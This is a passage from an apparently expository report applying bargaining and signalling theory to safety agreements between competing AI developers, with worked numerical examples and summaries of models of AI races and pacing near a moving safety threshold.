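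An agreement could be certain if a race wasted more. Suppose equally matched developers would earn 7 each in a race, while a developer with a better model would earn 11 and its rival 3. A developer with a good model would expect to earn only 9 from racing, so both would accept an agreement that gave them 10 each. Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that if conflict wastes little and each side can reject any settlement, every bargaining procedure carries some risk of conflict. They suggest that a third party could remove this risk with a subsidy. In the example where a race wastes 2, a subsidy of 2 per period would be just enough.

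### The price of responsive terms

In the earlier case, only A's breakdown payoff (2 or 5) is private. If the developers insist on the Nash shares, 9 for the strong type and 7.5 for the weak type, the strong type's claim must carry a risk that the weak type would not want to take.

Let a claim to be weak lead to certain agreement, and let a claim to be strong lead to breakdown with probability p. The weak type is honest if

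7.5 ≥ 9(1 − p) + 2p, so p ≥ 1.5/7 ≈ 0.21.

The strong type is honest if

9(1 − p) + 5p ≥ 7.5, so p ≤ 1.5/4 = 0.375.

Any probability between these limits separates the two types. The weak type loses 7 of its promised 9 in a breakdown and the strong type loses only 4, so the strong type is willing to take a larger risk.

The strong type doesn't get the full benefit of its better terms. At the lowest workable risk, it expects about 8.14, only 0.64 more than the weak type's 7.5. The table shows what happens if the developers promise the strong type a different share while the weak type still gets 7.5.

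| Share promised to the strong type | Lowest workable risk of breakdown | Strong type's expected payoff | B's expected payoff against the strong type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 7.75 | 11.58 |
| 9 | 21% | 8.14 | 10.14 |
| 10 | 31% | 8.44 | 9.06 |
| 12 | 45% | 8.85 | 7.55 |
| 13 | 50% | 9.00 | 7.00 |

To give the strong type an expected payoff of 9, the developers would have to promise it 13 and accept an even chance of breakdown. B would then gain nothing from dealing with that type.

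There is a simple reason for these numbers. The weak type can always copy the strong type's claim. It would then get the same payoff as the strong type, except that it would get 3 less in a breakdown. Honesty therefore requires that

strong type's expected payoff − weak type's expected payoff ≤ 3p.

Without a risk of breakdown, a party with low losses could not get different terms from a party with high losses. Fey and Ramsay show that when the costs of war are private, a state with lower costs expects at least as large a payoff as it would with higher costs, and faces at least as great a risk of war. This holds in every equilibrium of every bargaining procedure.

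Responsive terms are not always worth the risk of breakdown. Suppose the two types are equally likely. With the Nash shares and a 21 percent risk, the weak type gets 7.5, the strong type expects 8.14, and B expects 11.32. If the developers instead gave A 8.25 whatever its type, B would get 11.75, so B and both types of A would be better off.

B prefers the responsive terms to a fixed share of 8.14 for A only if the chance that A is weak is above 8/11, the same threshold as for the single offer. The fixed share would leave the strong type no worse off and the weak type better off, and B would get 11.86. Under the responsive terms, B gets 12.5 from the weak type and 10.14 from the strong. With either the responsive terms or the single offer, B risks losing the strong type's agreement in order to give the weak type less.

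Insisting that both developers always gain equally relative to their breakdown payoffs sounds fairer but can be more damaging. A's gain would then have to be the same whether A is strong or weak, so a strong A would need an expected payoff 3 higher than a weak A's. By the inequality above, p would have to be 1, and every claim to be strong would end the talks. Van Damme and Lang prove that with independent types, an equal-gains rule always leads to breakdown except possibly when both parties have their lowest breakdown payoffs.

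### What follows for safety talks

A might tell B, "We would do quite well in a race, so you will have to offer us better terms." If B cannot check this, and A gives up nothing by saying it, B has no reason to offer better terms. A procedure that gave A better terms for making the claim would do so whether or not the claim was true. As long as the developers want to be certain of an agreement, neither can improve its expected terms by making an unverified claim about how little it would lose from breakdown.

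This conclusion depends on both developers knowing that they would gain from an agreement. Developers who both fear a disaster may know this. But if one might privately think safety limits are worthless, they are closer to the buyer and seller who don't know whether to trade, and even a fixed deal may not be enough.

Whether the theorem applies also depends on what information is private. A developer may hide how much it would lose by slowing down, for example because it has to pay for computers it would no longer use. This is private information about the agreement, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Fey and colleagues contrast trade with conflict on this point. In trade, a buyer who values a good highly loses more by waiting, so delay can reveal what the buyer is willing to pay. In their conflict model, all types value a settlement equally, and a weak state can imitate a strong one by holding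 out for a better offer.

Public news about A, such as the loss of a major customer, could still worsen A's terms, because B's beliefs about A can affect the choice of fixed share. That share should also be no lower than the breakdown payoff of the strongest type of A that B considers possible, since a lower share would risk a refusal. A may therefore benefit from B's uncertainty without making any claim. Fixed terms also have the advantage, as van Damme and Lang point out, that neither side has to reveal anything about its breakdown payoff. Developers may regard such information as sensitive.

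If A can prove its claim by showing B reliable evidence of its breakdown payoff, the payoff is no longer private and the theorem no longer applies. Audited accounts might provide such evidence about a developer's other business. But the best evidence that A would do well in a race could be the details of an unreleased model, and showing them to B might help B catch up, which is the same difficulty Japan faced in 1904.

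The proof covers direct negotiations between developers as well as procedures in which a mediator collects reports, because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, a mediator could ask both parties for their types and then carry out whatever they would have done. Neither party would want to lie to this mediator, because it would then also have wanted to behave differently in the original talks. For example, B's single offer of 2 is equivalent to a procedure in which A gets 2 if it reports that it is weak and the talks fail if it reports that it is strong. The developers therefore cannot escape the result by changing the order of offers or adding rounds.

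### Would they let the talks fail?

The responsive terms described above need a 21 percent chance of breakdown after A claims to be strong. But if only the strong type makes this claim, both developers know that A is strong, and both would rather sign at 9 and 11 than race. If they signed instead, the claim would carry no risk and the weak type would make it too. Van Damme and Lang argue that rational parties will not adopt a procedure they expect to abandon. Ausubel and colleagues report a similar criticism of the best procedures for buyers and sellers, which require the two to walk away from gains they know exist.

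This objection weakens the case for responsive terms but not the case for the theorem. If the developers keep negotiating until they agree, they end up with an efficient deal, which cannot reward private strength. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) describes a classic result that supports this. If a seller can keep making offers to a patient buyer, and both know that they gain by trading, the seller ends up charging about the lowest price that any type of buyer would pay. For developers who race while they talk, this suggests that B would soon raise its offer to about 5, and both types of A would accept it.

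A final deadline can bring back the risk of war. Fey and colleagues let a side whose offer is rejected make one last offer. As the loss from delay shrinks, the parties behave as they would with a single offer, which carries that risk. Fey and colleagues also find that, in their model, a state that reveals its weakness by accepting an offer doesn't invite further demands. If A accepts 2, B learns that A is weak, but 2 was already the least that a weak A would take.

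Ali and colleagues consider bargaining over a policy when the party with the veto wants some change but not too much. They find that repeated offers need not lead to the same terms for every type of veto holder. The proposer can start with a modest policy that only the more reluctant types accept, then propose a larger change to the others. A negotiation over the strictness of a safety standard might resemble this more than it resembles a division of money.

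### When nobody enforces the deal

We have assumed in this discussion that the developers keep what they sign. If they don't have to, A's private information also affects whether B can trust it. Suppose again that the discount factor is 0.5 and that A pays B at the end of each period. The weak type of A would honour a payment of up to 2. The strong type would keep the agreement only if

2 × (10 − t) ≥ 14 + 5, so t ≤ 0.5.

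B needs at least 0.5 to keep its own promise, so 0.5 is the only payment at which B and both types of A would comply. B would then earn 10.5 per period, worth 21. If B insisted on a payment of 2, it would earn 12 per period from the weak type, worth 24, but the strong type would accept the terms and then race. B would then get nothing in the first period and 7 in each later one, worth 7 in total. B therefore prefers to demand 2 if it thinks the chance that A is weak is above 14/17, or about 82 percent. If A is in fact strong, B finds out only when A breaks the agreement.

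A can argue for better terms by claiming to be strong, but in doing so A also tells B that it would have less to lose by cheating.

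## Signals, delay and reputation

A cannot persuade B just by announcing what it would lose from a breakdown, because A would make whichever claim helped it most. A may be able to persuade B by giving up money, holding out for a long time, or showing B its records.

### What a signal has to cost

Suppose B worries that A will break its promise, because B doesn't know whether A's breakdown payoff is 2 or 7. B has posted a bond large enough to keep B honest, and neither developer pays the other. With a discount factor of 0.5, A keeps the agreement if its breakdown payoff is 2 and races at once if it is 7. B earns 20 in total if it joins and A keeps the agreement, 7 if it joins and A races at once, and 14 if both race from the start. B therefore joins only if it believes the chance that A will keep the agreement is at least 7/13, or about 54 percent.

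If B is more doubtful than that, a reliable A can try to set itself apart with a costly gesture, such as postponing a profitable product. Admission to the agreement is worth 16 to a reliable A, which gets 20 with it and 4 without it. An unreliable A would get 14 once and 7 in every later period, for a total of 21, against 14 without the agreement. Admission is worth only 7 to it. The gesture tells the two apart if

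7 < cost of the gesture < 16.

If the gesture cost less than 7, an unreliable A would make it too and B would learn nothing, because a signal is informative only if its cost deters the type it is meant to screen out.

Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal only has to be too damaging for a dishonest sender to send, so an honest sender doesn't necessarily have to lose anything by sending it. But the gesture here imposes the same loss on both types, so a reliable A has to throw away almost half of what it gains from the agreement.

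### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a leader can signal resolve. Leaders can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops that the state has to pay for whatever happens next. They can also tie their hands by ensuring they will be penalised if they back down, for instance through a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

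A would lose much less by tying its hands. A penalty of slightly more than 1 for racing would keep an unreliable A to its commitment, just as the bond does for B, so A would never incur the penalty. Both types would accept it, so B still wouldn't know A's type, but B wouldn't need to know because both types would keep the commitment.

Such a penalty is hard to find. Yoder argues that states have few ways to bind themselves when they promise cooperation. Voters who punish a leader for backing down from a threat may not mind if the leader breaks a promise to a rival, and experiments have found that these "audience costs" are weaker or absent for assurances. States therefore reassure each other mainly by taking steps that hurt even a sincere state. A country that cuts its army to reassure one neighbour becomes more vulnerable to all the others, much as a developer that slows down for one rival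 falls behind the rest. Signing an arms control treaty reveals little about a state's intentions unless the treaty favours the other side, because a hostile state would also sign a treaty that favoured itself.

Some actions both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilisation costs money whether or not war follows, and also raises the chance of winning one. In his model, unlike Fearon's, states sometimes bluff. A new data centre is similar because its owner pays for it whether or not there is a race, and earns more from a race once it is running. Building one makes a developer more believable when it threatens to race and less believable when it promises to hold back.

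There is some experimental evidence that people respond to these signals. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Israeli Knesset and found that both kinds of signal affected how leaders and the public judged a state's resolve. In Quek (2016), *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, participants randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents did not give way as the senders expected. Both studies concern resolve, so neither shows that a costly signal would make a promise of restraint more believable.

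In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek adds installment costs, which the sender pays over time, and reducible costs, which the sender can later partly offset. In his experiments, all four kinds of cost improved credibility when they were high, but only reducible costs improved it when they were low.

### The conflict between bargaining and trust

If A gives up 15 to enter the agreement, it may earn B's trust, but it also shows that it would lose at least 15 without the agreement. B can then ask for better terms. A would like B to think A's breakdown loss is small when they bargain over terms, but large when B decides whether to rely on A's promise.

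We can put both motives into one calculation. Suppose B has posted no bond, and A pays B at the end of each period. An A with a breakdown payoff of b will honour a payment t if

2 × (10 − t) ≥ 14 + b, so t ≤ 3 − b/2.

B needs at least 0.5 to keep its own promise. If B demands the largest payment that it thinks A would honour, A's earnings depend on what B believes:

| What B believes A would get in breakdown | Payment from A per period | What A earns per period |
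|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 6 or more | No agreement | Its true breakdown payoff |

If A's true payoff is 2, it would gain 1.5 per period by convincing B that its payoff is 5. If it convinced B that its payoff is 6, it would lose the agreement and earn only 2. If A's true payoff is 7, it would also want B to believe 5, because B would then sign and A could race for a total of 21 instead of 14. Since developers with high and low payoffs would both claim 5, B learns nothing from the claim.

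This conflict comes from combining bargaining theory with the theory of self-enforcing agreements, and is not an established result of either. It resembles what economists call countervailing incentives. *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models* (Aguirre and Beitia, 2014) uses the term for cases in which a party wants to overstate or understate its private information, depending on what that information is. In a 1989 model by Tracy Lewis and David Sappington, a regulator doesn't know a firm's costs, but knows that firms with a higher cost per unit have lower fixed costs. A firm that exaggerates one therefore understates the other. Firms with a low cost per unit want to overstate it, firms with a high one want to understate it, and the regulator's best contract treats a group in the middle alike. However, the regulator in this model can commit to a contract, while B has to bargain.

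Yoder describes a similar tension between states, although it concerns their goals rather than their losses. A state tries to make its goals look compatible with a rival's when it wants to reassure the rival and incompatible when it wants concessions, but it may need to do both at once. The threat "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the target also believes it will be safe after stopping, so the sender has to look hostile enough to shoot but not so hostile that it would shoot anyway.

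Yoder also explains why a rising power finds it hard to reassure others. Its cooperation today may reflect its weakness, which will not last. In the early 2000s, even a China with hostile aims would have had reason to cooperate with the United States, because cooperation let it keep growing without provoking containment. A developer that is catching up has the same problem. If its breakdown payoff is 2 now but will be 7 in a few years, its good conduct now is weak evidence of what it will do then. Its threats do not lose credibility in the same way, because it will only become more willing to carry them out.

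A penalty for cheating can ease the conflict because it lets A show that it is reliable without showing that it is weak. With a breakdown payoff of 7, A would honour the payment of 0.5 if it faced a penalty of 2. But a penalty can also worsen A's terms by allowing it to promise more. With a breakdown payoff of 5, A could honour a payment of 1 if it faced a penalty of 1, which is what it would pay under the Nash solution.

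### Delay

Giving up money can make A look reliable, but it cannot show that A is a strong bargainer. Suppose again that a weak A would get 2 in a breakdown and a strong A would get 5, and that B would give A 7.5 if it believed A was weak and 9 if it believed A was strong. If A and B are sure to sign either way, looking strong is worth 1.5 per period to both types of A, so the weak type would give up as much money to look strong as the strong type would.

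The types do differ in how much they mind an impasse. Suppose the payoffs are monthly earnings and both developers discount the future at a rate of 0.1 a month. A could sign at once for 7.5, or race for T months and then sign for 9. The months of delay account for a share 1 − e^(−0.1T) of the total discounted value of the future. This share has the same effect as the risk of breakdown attached to a claim of strength, so the same limits apply. The share must be at least 0.21 to deter a weak A and at most 0.375 for a strong A to accept the delay, so the delay must last between 2.4 and 4.7 months. Ausubel and colleagues note that results about the probability of trade carry over to the timing of trade in this way when both parties discount at the same rate.

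Delay works as a signal here only because a strong A earns more than a weak A while it waits. If a regulator suspended both developers during the talks, a weak A could hold out as long as a strong one.

As with a deliberate risk of breakdown, both developers would want to abandon the delay as soon as it had shown that A was strong. A therefore needs a way to make itself unavailable, such as sending its negotiators home until a fixed date. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a 1987 model by Anat Admati and Motty Perry in which a buyer can commit to delaying its reply, and the length of the delay reveals how much the buyer values the good. Wolitzky also reports that strikes over union contracts seem to be more frequent and longer when uncertainty about private information is greater, as the theory predicts.

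### A contest of stubbornness

A party can also hold out in the hope that its opponent will think it cannot give in. In Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's 2000 model of this, each party is either flexible or stubborn, and a stubborn party never accepts less than it demands. Flexible parties can pretend to be stubborn, so even a small chance of real stubbornness can affect the outcome.

In the version Wolitzky presents, neither party earns anything during the impasse. We adapt it to the running example by letting A earn 2 a month and B earn 7 while they wait. Each demands 12 and offers 8, the discount rate is again 0.1 a month, and each thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the other is stubborn.

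A flexible A must be indifferent between giving in now and waiting a little longer. If it strictly preferred one, B could predict when A would give in and would adjust its own plans, which would upset the equilibrium. Waiting costs A 6 per month, because it earns 2 instead of the 8 that B has offered. If B gives in, A earns 12 instead of 8 from then on, and that gain is worth 4/0.1 = 40. The cost and the expected gain balance if B gives in at a rate of 6/40 = 0.15 per month. In general,

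rival's concession rate = discount rate × (offer − own impasse payoff) / (own demand − offer).

B loses only 1 per month by waiting, so A needs to give in at a rate of just 1/40 = 0.025 per month to keep B waiting.

It may seem odd that B, which minds the impasse less, gives in faster. But this also means that B's reputation for stubbornness grows faster. The longer B holds out when a flexible B would probably have conceded, the more A suspects that B is stubborn. Starting from 5 percent, that suspicion would reach certainty after

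ln(20) / 0.15 ≈ 20 months.

For A, the same calculation gives about 120 months. The two reputations must reach certainty at the same time, because a flexible party gives in as soon as it is sure that its opponent never will. A must therefore make up the difference at the start, by giving in immediately with a probability of about 0.92. If A does not give in then, B raises its estimate that A is stubborn from 5 to 61 percent, and both reputations reach certainty after 20 months.

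A flexible A can expect only 8 from this contest, while a flexible B can expect about 11.7. There is a 1 in 400 chance that both are stubborn, in which case they never agree. A could offset its weakness only with a much stronger initial reputation. B would be the one to give in first only if it believed at the outset that there was more than a 61 percent chance that A was stubborn.

As stubbornness becomes rarer, the contest becomes more one-sided. If each side has a 1 percent chance of being stubborn, A gives in at once with a probability of 0.98. But A loses mainly because 12 is too high a demand for a party that would get only 2 in breakdown. If A instead demands 7.5 and B demands 14, A's reputation grows faster, and B gives in at once with a probability of about 0.56. A modest demand helps because it leaves the opponent more to lose by waiting. If stubborn types are very rare and might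 insist on any demand, each developer can secure almost its share under the Nash solution, which is 7.5 for A and 12.5 for B. In Abreu and Gul's original model, the shares approach the division that Rubinstein found with alternating offers.

In this model, A and B can only wait or give in, but real negotiators can also change their offers. Abreu and Gul show that allowing such changes makes little difference when offers are frequent. A party that softens its demand reveals that it is flexible. Its opponent may still be stubborn, so the party soon has to accept roughly what the opponent demands. The model's predictions about compromise fit the evidence least well. Wolitzky notes that field studies find more compromise than the model predicts, including many offers on eBay to split the difference, and that in union negotiations one side rarely concedes completely.

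Deadlines affect when parties reach agreement. In a 2016 model by Jack Fanning, agreements are most frequent at the very beginning and just before the deadline, with few in between. Wolitzky considers this pattern realistic.

### When a party can leave

Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel added outside options to this kind of model in 2002. An outside option can make it pointless to pretend to be stubborn. Suppose A could leave the talks for good and earn 9 elsewhere. A would then never accept B's offer of 8. If B kept insisting on 12, A would eventually conclude that B was stubborn and leave, leaving B with 7. A flexible B does better by dropping the pretence and settling on 9 for A and 11 for itself.

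Outside options don't always prevent delay or breakdown. Wolitzky cites work by Alp Atakan and Mehmet Ekmekci in which the outside option is the chance to find another bargaining partner. The outcome is then inefficient even when stubborn types are extremely rare.

The freedom to leave can also stop offers from improving. If A stays at the table and a patient B can keep making offers, we would expect B to raise its offer to about 5 fairly soon. But suppose the 2 or 5 is what A could get by leaving for good. If B thinks A is probably weak, it starts by offering 2. A strong A knows that B will never offer more than 5, which it can get at once by leaving, so it leaves before B can improve its offer. Wolitzky describes the same effect in a market where the seller never cuts its price because buyers can shop elsewhere.

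### Showing the evidence

If A can prove its breakdown payoff, B can also learn from A's silence. Suppose the payoff could be 2, 3, 4 or 5, and B gives each type its Nash share. An A with a payoff of 5 would show its accounts to avoid getting the terms of an average developer. B would then expect a lower average payoff among developers that stayed silent, so an A with a payoff of 4 would show its accounts too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only the weakest type had nothing to gain by showing its accounts.

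This can leave A worse off than if it had no evidence to show. Suppose B makes a single offer and thinks A is equally likely to have a payoff of 2 or 5. Without evidence, B offers 5 to be safe, which benefits a weak A. If a strong A can prove its strength, B may take silence as a sign of weakness and offer 2. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this, in which a party that learns the other's private information can offer the other only the least it would accept. It finds that in some equilibria the party with evidence does worse than if it could disclose nothing.

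Unravelling can also fail if disclosure is expensive or if B does not know whether A has any evidence. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, add an example in which disclosure would also reveal a weakness. Two countries dispute a territory, and the first does not know whether the second has a strong army. The second could let inspectors in, but they would also discover which of two locations is its weak point. The first country would not risk a surprise attack if it had to guess the location, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. After an inspection it would attack. A strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and war can follow even though it could have proved its strength.

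DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each party hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other's device before it reveals anything. In the running example, it could work as follows:

- B's program commits to giving A 9 if A proves a payoff of 5, and 7.5 if A proves a payoff of 2. It races if A proves nothing.
- A's program checks that B's program contains this commitment. If so, it reveals A's payoff and accepts the terms.
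- If B's program contains anything else, A's program reveals nothing and races.

A weak A would like the strong type's terms, but it cannot prove a payoff of 5. It gets 7.5 by disclosing and 2 by refusing, so it discloses. The terms now depend on A's private information without any risk of breakdown, which would be impossible if A could only make unverified claims. The second country in the war example could likewise admit inspectors only if the first had bound itself not to attack.

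DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives every type at least what it could secure if the others punished it as harshly as possible without revealing their private information. The secrecy matters because a punisher that had revealed its information might be open to exploitation.

The simplest programs of this kind cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so a harmless difference in the code would prevent cooperation. Programs that instead predict each other's behaviour could simulate each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, which eventually stops the chain of simulations. A cheater can sometimes exploit this, but if the probability is 1 percent, the cheater gains at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

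DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 were transparent enough for this. A developer would have to prove that the program it showed controlled its decisions, and reading the program might reveal the secret before the other side had met the conditions. They suggest letting copies of two AI agents inspect each other inside a secure box, which deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out information that the other's device has refused to disclose. Agents trained separately by different developers might still not understand each other's commitments. The devices can also support many divisions, so the parties would still have to agree on one.

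*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that are easier to arrange because a court only has to check afterwards whether the parties kept them. In one example, two parties disputing a seaway agree to replace part of their conflict with a token version. An outcome that would have been worth v to a party is now worth 0.6v + 2, which is better whenever v is below 5. The paper argues that, because every payoff changes by the same formula, the parties would probably make the same choices as before and both end up better off. Neither has to reveal what it would have lost in the original conflict.

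## Models of AI developers who share a risk of disaster

In the running example, we assumed that A would earn 2 in breakdown and B would earn 7. Several models of AI races derive such payoffs from the developers' capabilities and the chance that racing ends in disaster. Because one developer's haste can cause a disaster that ruins both, even a developer that would do well in a race has reason to fear it.

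These models go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which competing teams each choose once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) presents a version in which a disaster is worth 0 to each team, its own safe win is worth 1, and another team's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If two equally matched teams have an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster, each expects 0.8 when e is 0 and 0.4 when e is 1. When e is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster, which Aarne and Petrie also assume.

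Each team chooses only once and can't respond to the others, so the model can't represent promises that a team might later keep or break.

### A moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

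There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which it happens) may grow as the firm moves further above the threshold. Pausing alone doesn't remove the risk for a leader already above it, because the risk lasts until safety catches up.

A firm's profits grow at α × own speed − β × rival's speed, by the formula given earlier. Each firm's profits therefore grow at α − β if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace along the threshold. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's profit growth, but it exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits permanently.

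Suppose that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, and that both firms start on the threshold with profits of 1 per unit of time. With a discount rate of r, all future profits are worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both pace, and

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

Pacing is therefore worth more when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β).

A second cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows from full speed to g, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, but it avoids the hazard for as long as it stays in front. The rival's speed doesn't change, so β doesn't affect the comparison. The leader therefore gains from slowing down alone only if λ is above (1 − g)α.

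Fudenberg and Koh first consider strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the safety threshold. The two cutoffs then separate three regimes:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has tied firms on the threshold pacing forever.
- If the hazard is between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

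With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. They may prefer racing even at a level of risk that would alarm the public. If pacing would cut each firm's annual profit growth from 30 to 20 percent, for example, the formula implies that the firms would race unless racing brought an annual chance of disaster of more than about 10 percent. This result depends on the assumptions that firms care only about profits and that profits grow at a constant rate indefinitely.

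Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs. Patience has no effect on the cutoffs if the hazard is constant, whereas the agreement in the running example depended heavily on the discount factor. The results differ because rivals here observe each other continuously and can respond at once, so a firm that cheats earns no extra profit before rivals react. Patience helps when the hazard rises with distance, since a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

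### A leader that slows down alone

Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace together, but neither can make that happen just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader on the threshold at a capability of 0.20 and a follower at 0.10. They use the values of α, β and g given above, a discount rate of 3, and a rising hazard with an effective value of 0.9.

If both developers race at once, the leader's future profits are worth 0.3448 for every unit of its current profit. If the leader instead paces until the follower catches up, but the follower then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its future profits are worth only 0.3396.

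The same slowdown is worth about 0.370 if the follower starts pacing once it has caught up. The leader therefore risks losing 1.5 percent of its value for a possible gain of about 7 percent. It should slow down if it sees at least a 17 percent chance that the follower will join it.

In some equilibria, a firm that pauses relies on its rival's wish to avoid disaster rather than on the threat of a race, and that wish protects both firms. Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to calculate a minimum payoff for each firm, and from that an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. The limit holds only if, among other conditions, safety advances at more than half the firms' top speed. They also find cases in which both firms do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing it steadily.

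### Firms with different stakes

Fudenberg and Koh study unequal firms by giving each firm its own profit function. Suppose the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, where α is now the smallest proportional return that either firm gets from its own progress. Then tied firms on the threshold can pace permanently if and only if each prefers this to both racing. As in the running example, the threat of permanent racing after the first breach enforces the agreement.

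Suppose α is 2 for both developers, but β is 1 for A and 0.4 for B, so B's profits suffer less when its rival advances. If both race, A's profits grow at a rate of 1 and B's at 1.6. With g at 0.5, A prefers pacing if the hazard is above 0.5, and B prefers it only if it is above 0.8. At a constant hazard of 0.6, A would pace and B would not, so the agreement fails.

At a discount rate of 3, A's future profits are worth 0.400 under pacing and 0.385 under racing, while B's are worth 0.455 under pacing and 0.500 under racing. B would gain from a race, so its breakdown loss is negative. A can't pay B to hold back either, because B would need at least 0.045 and A would lose only 0.015 from a race (assuming they start with equal profits).

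A payment could secure an agreement at a slightly higher hazard. At 0.7, A would lose 0.030 from a race and B would gain 0.022, so A could compensate B for not racing and still be better off than in a race. Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't include payments, but adding them would lower the hazard needed for an agreement from 0.8 to about 0.68.

Firms may also differ because one is already ahead. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader has to give up its lead by slowing down while the follower catches up. The table shows when a leader on the threshold would accept this. Both firms have α = 2 and β = 1, so joint pacing from a tie is worth 0.400.

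| Constant hazard | Value of mutual racing | Largest lead the leader would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | Profits 14% above the follower's |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | Profits 48% above |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | Profits 141% above |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | Any lead |

Having more profit to lose in a disaster doesn't make a leader more willing to slow down, because the gain from racing and the loss from a disaster both grow in proportion to its profits. A larger lead also takes the follower longer to close. An agreement could freeze the gap instead, but the follower might resist because its own progress adds no risk while it remains below the threshold.

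A leader could also share some of its technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes a model of this exchange by Stafford and Trager, inspired by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leader gains if the two are not too close in capability. A close rival presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up the race for a share of the leader's technology.

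### If one developer would survive the disaster

In reality, a disaster might end only one firm's profits. A specialised AI company might close while a diversified rival carried on, or regulators might shut down only the firm responsible.

We can add this to the model by supposing that a firm would keep a fraction s of its value after a disaster. Its hazard of λ then has the same effect on its choices as a hazard of

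λ × (1 − s).

A firm with a cutoff of 0.5 would pace at a hazard of 0.6 if it expected to lose everything. If it expected to keep more than a sixth of its value, its effective hazard would fall below 0.5 and it would race. A fairly small difference in what the firms expect to keep could therefore prevent an agreement.

Legal liability has the opposite effect. If B had to pay damages worth half its value on top of losing its profits, a hazard of 0.6 would count as 0.9, which is above B's cutoff of 0.8, so B would pace. But a firm that has lost its profits may be unable to pay, so it would need insurance or money set aside beforehand, like the bond discussed earlier.

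The follower's incentives would change most if a disaster hit only the leader. The follower could then gain the leader's customers and would have little reason to help the leader slow down.

### How a detection lag weakens pacing

Developers often use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. A capability earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed.

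A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of (1 − g) × lag before its rival can respond. The rival then races too, but the cheater keeps that lead until a disaster occurs.

Pacing fails at any lag when the hazard is below the lower cutoff and survives any lag when it is above the upper one. In between, pacing survives up to a maximum lag, provided that the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. With the numbers in the table and a constant hazard, this maximum is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at any lag.

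Unequal firms tolerate different lags. At a hazard of 0.9, both A (with β = 1) and B (with β = 0.4) would pace if they could see each other's progress immediately. Applied to each firm separately, the formula implies that A would keep the agreement at a lag of up to 0.61, but B would cheat at lags above about 0.31. B's limit is shorter because its rival's eventual response hurts it less, so the agreement holds only if the lag is within B's limit.

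Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest evaluators who work inside the companies, and mention METR, an organisation that assesses AI models, as a possible example. For A and B, such monitoring would be most useful at hazards between the cutoffs. It could not get B to pace at a hazard of 0.6, because B prefers the race even when it can hide nothing.

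### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) studies a harsher version of the problem, in which each firm advances at full speed until it stops and can never restart. Only developing the technology creates risk, not using it, so the danger disappears once both firms have stopped. The model works as if there were an unknown level of technology that triggers disaster if the leading firm reaches it.

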